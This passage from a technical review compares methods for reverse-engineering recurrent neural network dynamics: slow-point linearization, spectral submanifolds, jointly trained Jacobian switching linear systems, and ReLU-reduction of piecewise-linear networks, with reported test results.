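Marraffa and colleagues also conclude that the input's direction doesn't by itself determine the choice, since its projection onto the curve sometimes points towards the wrong attractor. This doesn't rule out a selection vector. Near the unstable fixed point, a constant input c moves the boundary along the slow mode by −(l·c)/λ, where l is the left eigenvector and λ is the unstable eigenvalue. A positive l·c moves the boundary in the negative direction and leaves the starting state on the positive side, so the sign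 of l·c still determines the choice to first order. SSMLearn's coordinates use Vᵀ, a perpendicular projection. If the published arrows use it too, they could point the wrong way because the Jacobian is non-normal.

In the angle-memory network, the apparent ring attractor is a loop containing one attractor and one saddle, connected by two paths. A third fixed point lies off the loop and has two unstable modes. The surface tangent to those modes contains the whole loop, so this point can supply both dimensions of the subspace, even though the two fixed points on the loop might supply only one.

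### The case against slow points

Marraffa and colleagues raise three objections to the usual analysis of slow points. The threshold for calling a point slow is subjective. Linear approximations are valid around fixed points but not around slow points. Even around a fixed point, the linear approximation can't cover a region with several fixed points or a cycle.

The objection to linearizing at slow points is partly right, because Sussillo and Barak's inequalities imply that the Jacobian at a slow point can describe how states collapse onto the slow line but not how they drift along it. Choosing a subspace requires only the line's direction, however, and the slow eigenvector still gives that direction wherever the drift changes little.

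A single linear map can't have two isolated attractors, which is a good reason not to simulate a decision with one Jacobian, but analysts usually linearize at many points and compare the results. Spectral submanifolds replace the subjective choice of a threshold with several subjective choices, because the analyst has to decide how many modes to include, what degree of polynomial to use and which trajectories to fit. Marraffa and colleagues recommend looking for a large gap between eigenvalues, which is also how analysts choose the dimension of a flat slow subspace.

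The method is better understood as an extension of the Jacobian analysis than as an alternative, because it needs at least the approximate location of a fixed point and its surface starts out along the Jacobian's eigenvectors. It produces a curved surface, which can contain several fixed points or a cycle, and an equation for the motion on that surface.

The number of nonlinear terms grows quickly with the number of modes. A fifth-order polynomial has 4 for one mode, 18 for two and 2,992 for ten, and each term needs a coefficient for every unit in the network. The surface also describes the network only after the fast modes have decayed, so it leaves out the brief responses by which a network selects an input or applies a "not".

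### Learning where to linearize

Another remedy is to train the network so that linearizations describe it well. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* adds a small companion network E, which takes the current state and returns a point e at which to linearize. A second system with its own state a then follows

e = E(a(t−1))

a(t) = e + J(e)·(a(t−1) − e) + J_inp(e)·(x(t) − x\*)

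where x\* is the constant input used for the linearization. Sussillo and Barak had to look up the nearest slow point at every step, whereas here the companion supplies a point for any state. The equation has no drift term, so it is accurate only if e is close to a true fixed point of the network.

Training adjusts all the parameters together to reduce the network's task error, the linear system's task error, the network's speed at e, and the distance between the network's state and a.

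In tests on a three-bit memory and on context-dependent integration, the new linear system followed whole trials with much less error than ordinary linearization. The comparison favored ordinary linearization, which Smith and colleagues restarted from the network's true state at every step to keep its errors from accumulating, while the new system ran on its own from beginning to end.

But joint training can change the network that the analyst wants to understand. A standard GRU solved the three-bit task with attractors for the eight memories and saddles between them. After joint training, the GRU used eight points with two or three eigenvalues very close to one, and the slow points between them were no longer saddles. The same thing happened when Smith and colleagues started from the standard GRU's weights. A researcher who studied the new network would miss the saddles that control switching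 in the standard one. Joint training hardly changed the solution to the integration task. One could also freeze the original network and train only its companion, but then nothing would make the original easier to linearize.

The method produces a Jacobian for every state, and its eigenvectors can vary from state to state. But when Smith and colleagues used the method in a model of 202 neurons recorded from a monkey reaching through mazes, the learned system had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial. One set of directions therefore described all 108 kinds of reach.

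Smith and colleagues compared these directions with those from jPCA, a method that looks for rotation within the leading PCs. Four of the five main planes of the learned system resembled the first four jPCA planes, and the rotation frequencies closely agreed. The planes matched less well than the frequencies, because they count an angle of 30° to 40° as a high overlap. A direction at 40° to a plane has 41% of its squared length outside that plane.

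### Simplifying piecewise-linear networks

In a network of ReLUs and linear units, curvature appears only as a change of matrix between linear regions, and the network is hard to analyze because there are many regions. Tamura and Tanaka's reduction method makes ReLUs linear one at a time, which removes boundaries between regions and leaves fewer matrices to analyze.

They first train a network with ten ReLUs, record which regions its trajectories visit, and solve for the fixed point in each region. A program then lists every combination of ReLUs that can be made linear without merging two regions with different fixed points. They retrain the network for each of the most promising combinations, gradually changing the selected ReLUs into linear units over 200 steps or epochs, with the original network as the teacher.

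Their tests included two memory tasks and four chaotic systems with between five and nine fixed points. The table shows how often each approach produced a working model that met their criteria for minimal size:

| Task | Small network trained directly | Larger network reduced and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chua system, 3 scrolls | 23% | 82% |
| Chua system, 4 scrolls | 3% | 49% |
| Chua system, 5 scrolls | 3% | 8% |
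| Dadras system | 0% | 15% |
| Two-bit memory | 48% | 92% |
| Three-bit memory | 29% | 78% |

The rule keeps fixed points in separate regions during the reduction, but they can still move during retraining. The reduced models had 96% to 99% of the fixed points in the right positions for the two simpler Chua systems, 81% for the third and only 22% for the Dadras system, where the original networks had already misplaced many. In the memory tasks, the successful models had all the memories in the right places but only about half of the expected saddles. Their errors were generally higher than those of the larger networks they came from.

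Listing the combinations took a median of 0.2 seconds for networks with 10 ReLUs and 10.2 seconds for those with 14. The number of possible combinations doubles with each additional ReLU, so listing them all is infeasible for a network with hundreds of ReLUs. After retraining, the analyst is also studying a simplified version of the original network, as with the jointly trained GRU.

This method gives an analyst fewer regions, each with an exact set of eigenvectors. It doesn't reduce the number of coordinates in each state, and the analyst still has to choose slow eigenvectors within each region.

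The method suits networks that store isolated memories better than networks that keep a running total. A piecewise-linear network can approximate a curved slow line with a chain of straight segments, one per region. If the state drifts slowly along the whole chain, most of those regions have no fixed point, so the rule allows the program to merge them. The merged region has only one matrix and one slow direction, so the curve becomes straight there unless retraining restores the bend elsewhere. For such a network, the rule would also have to prevent the program from merging regions whose matrices have an eigenvalue close to one.
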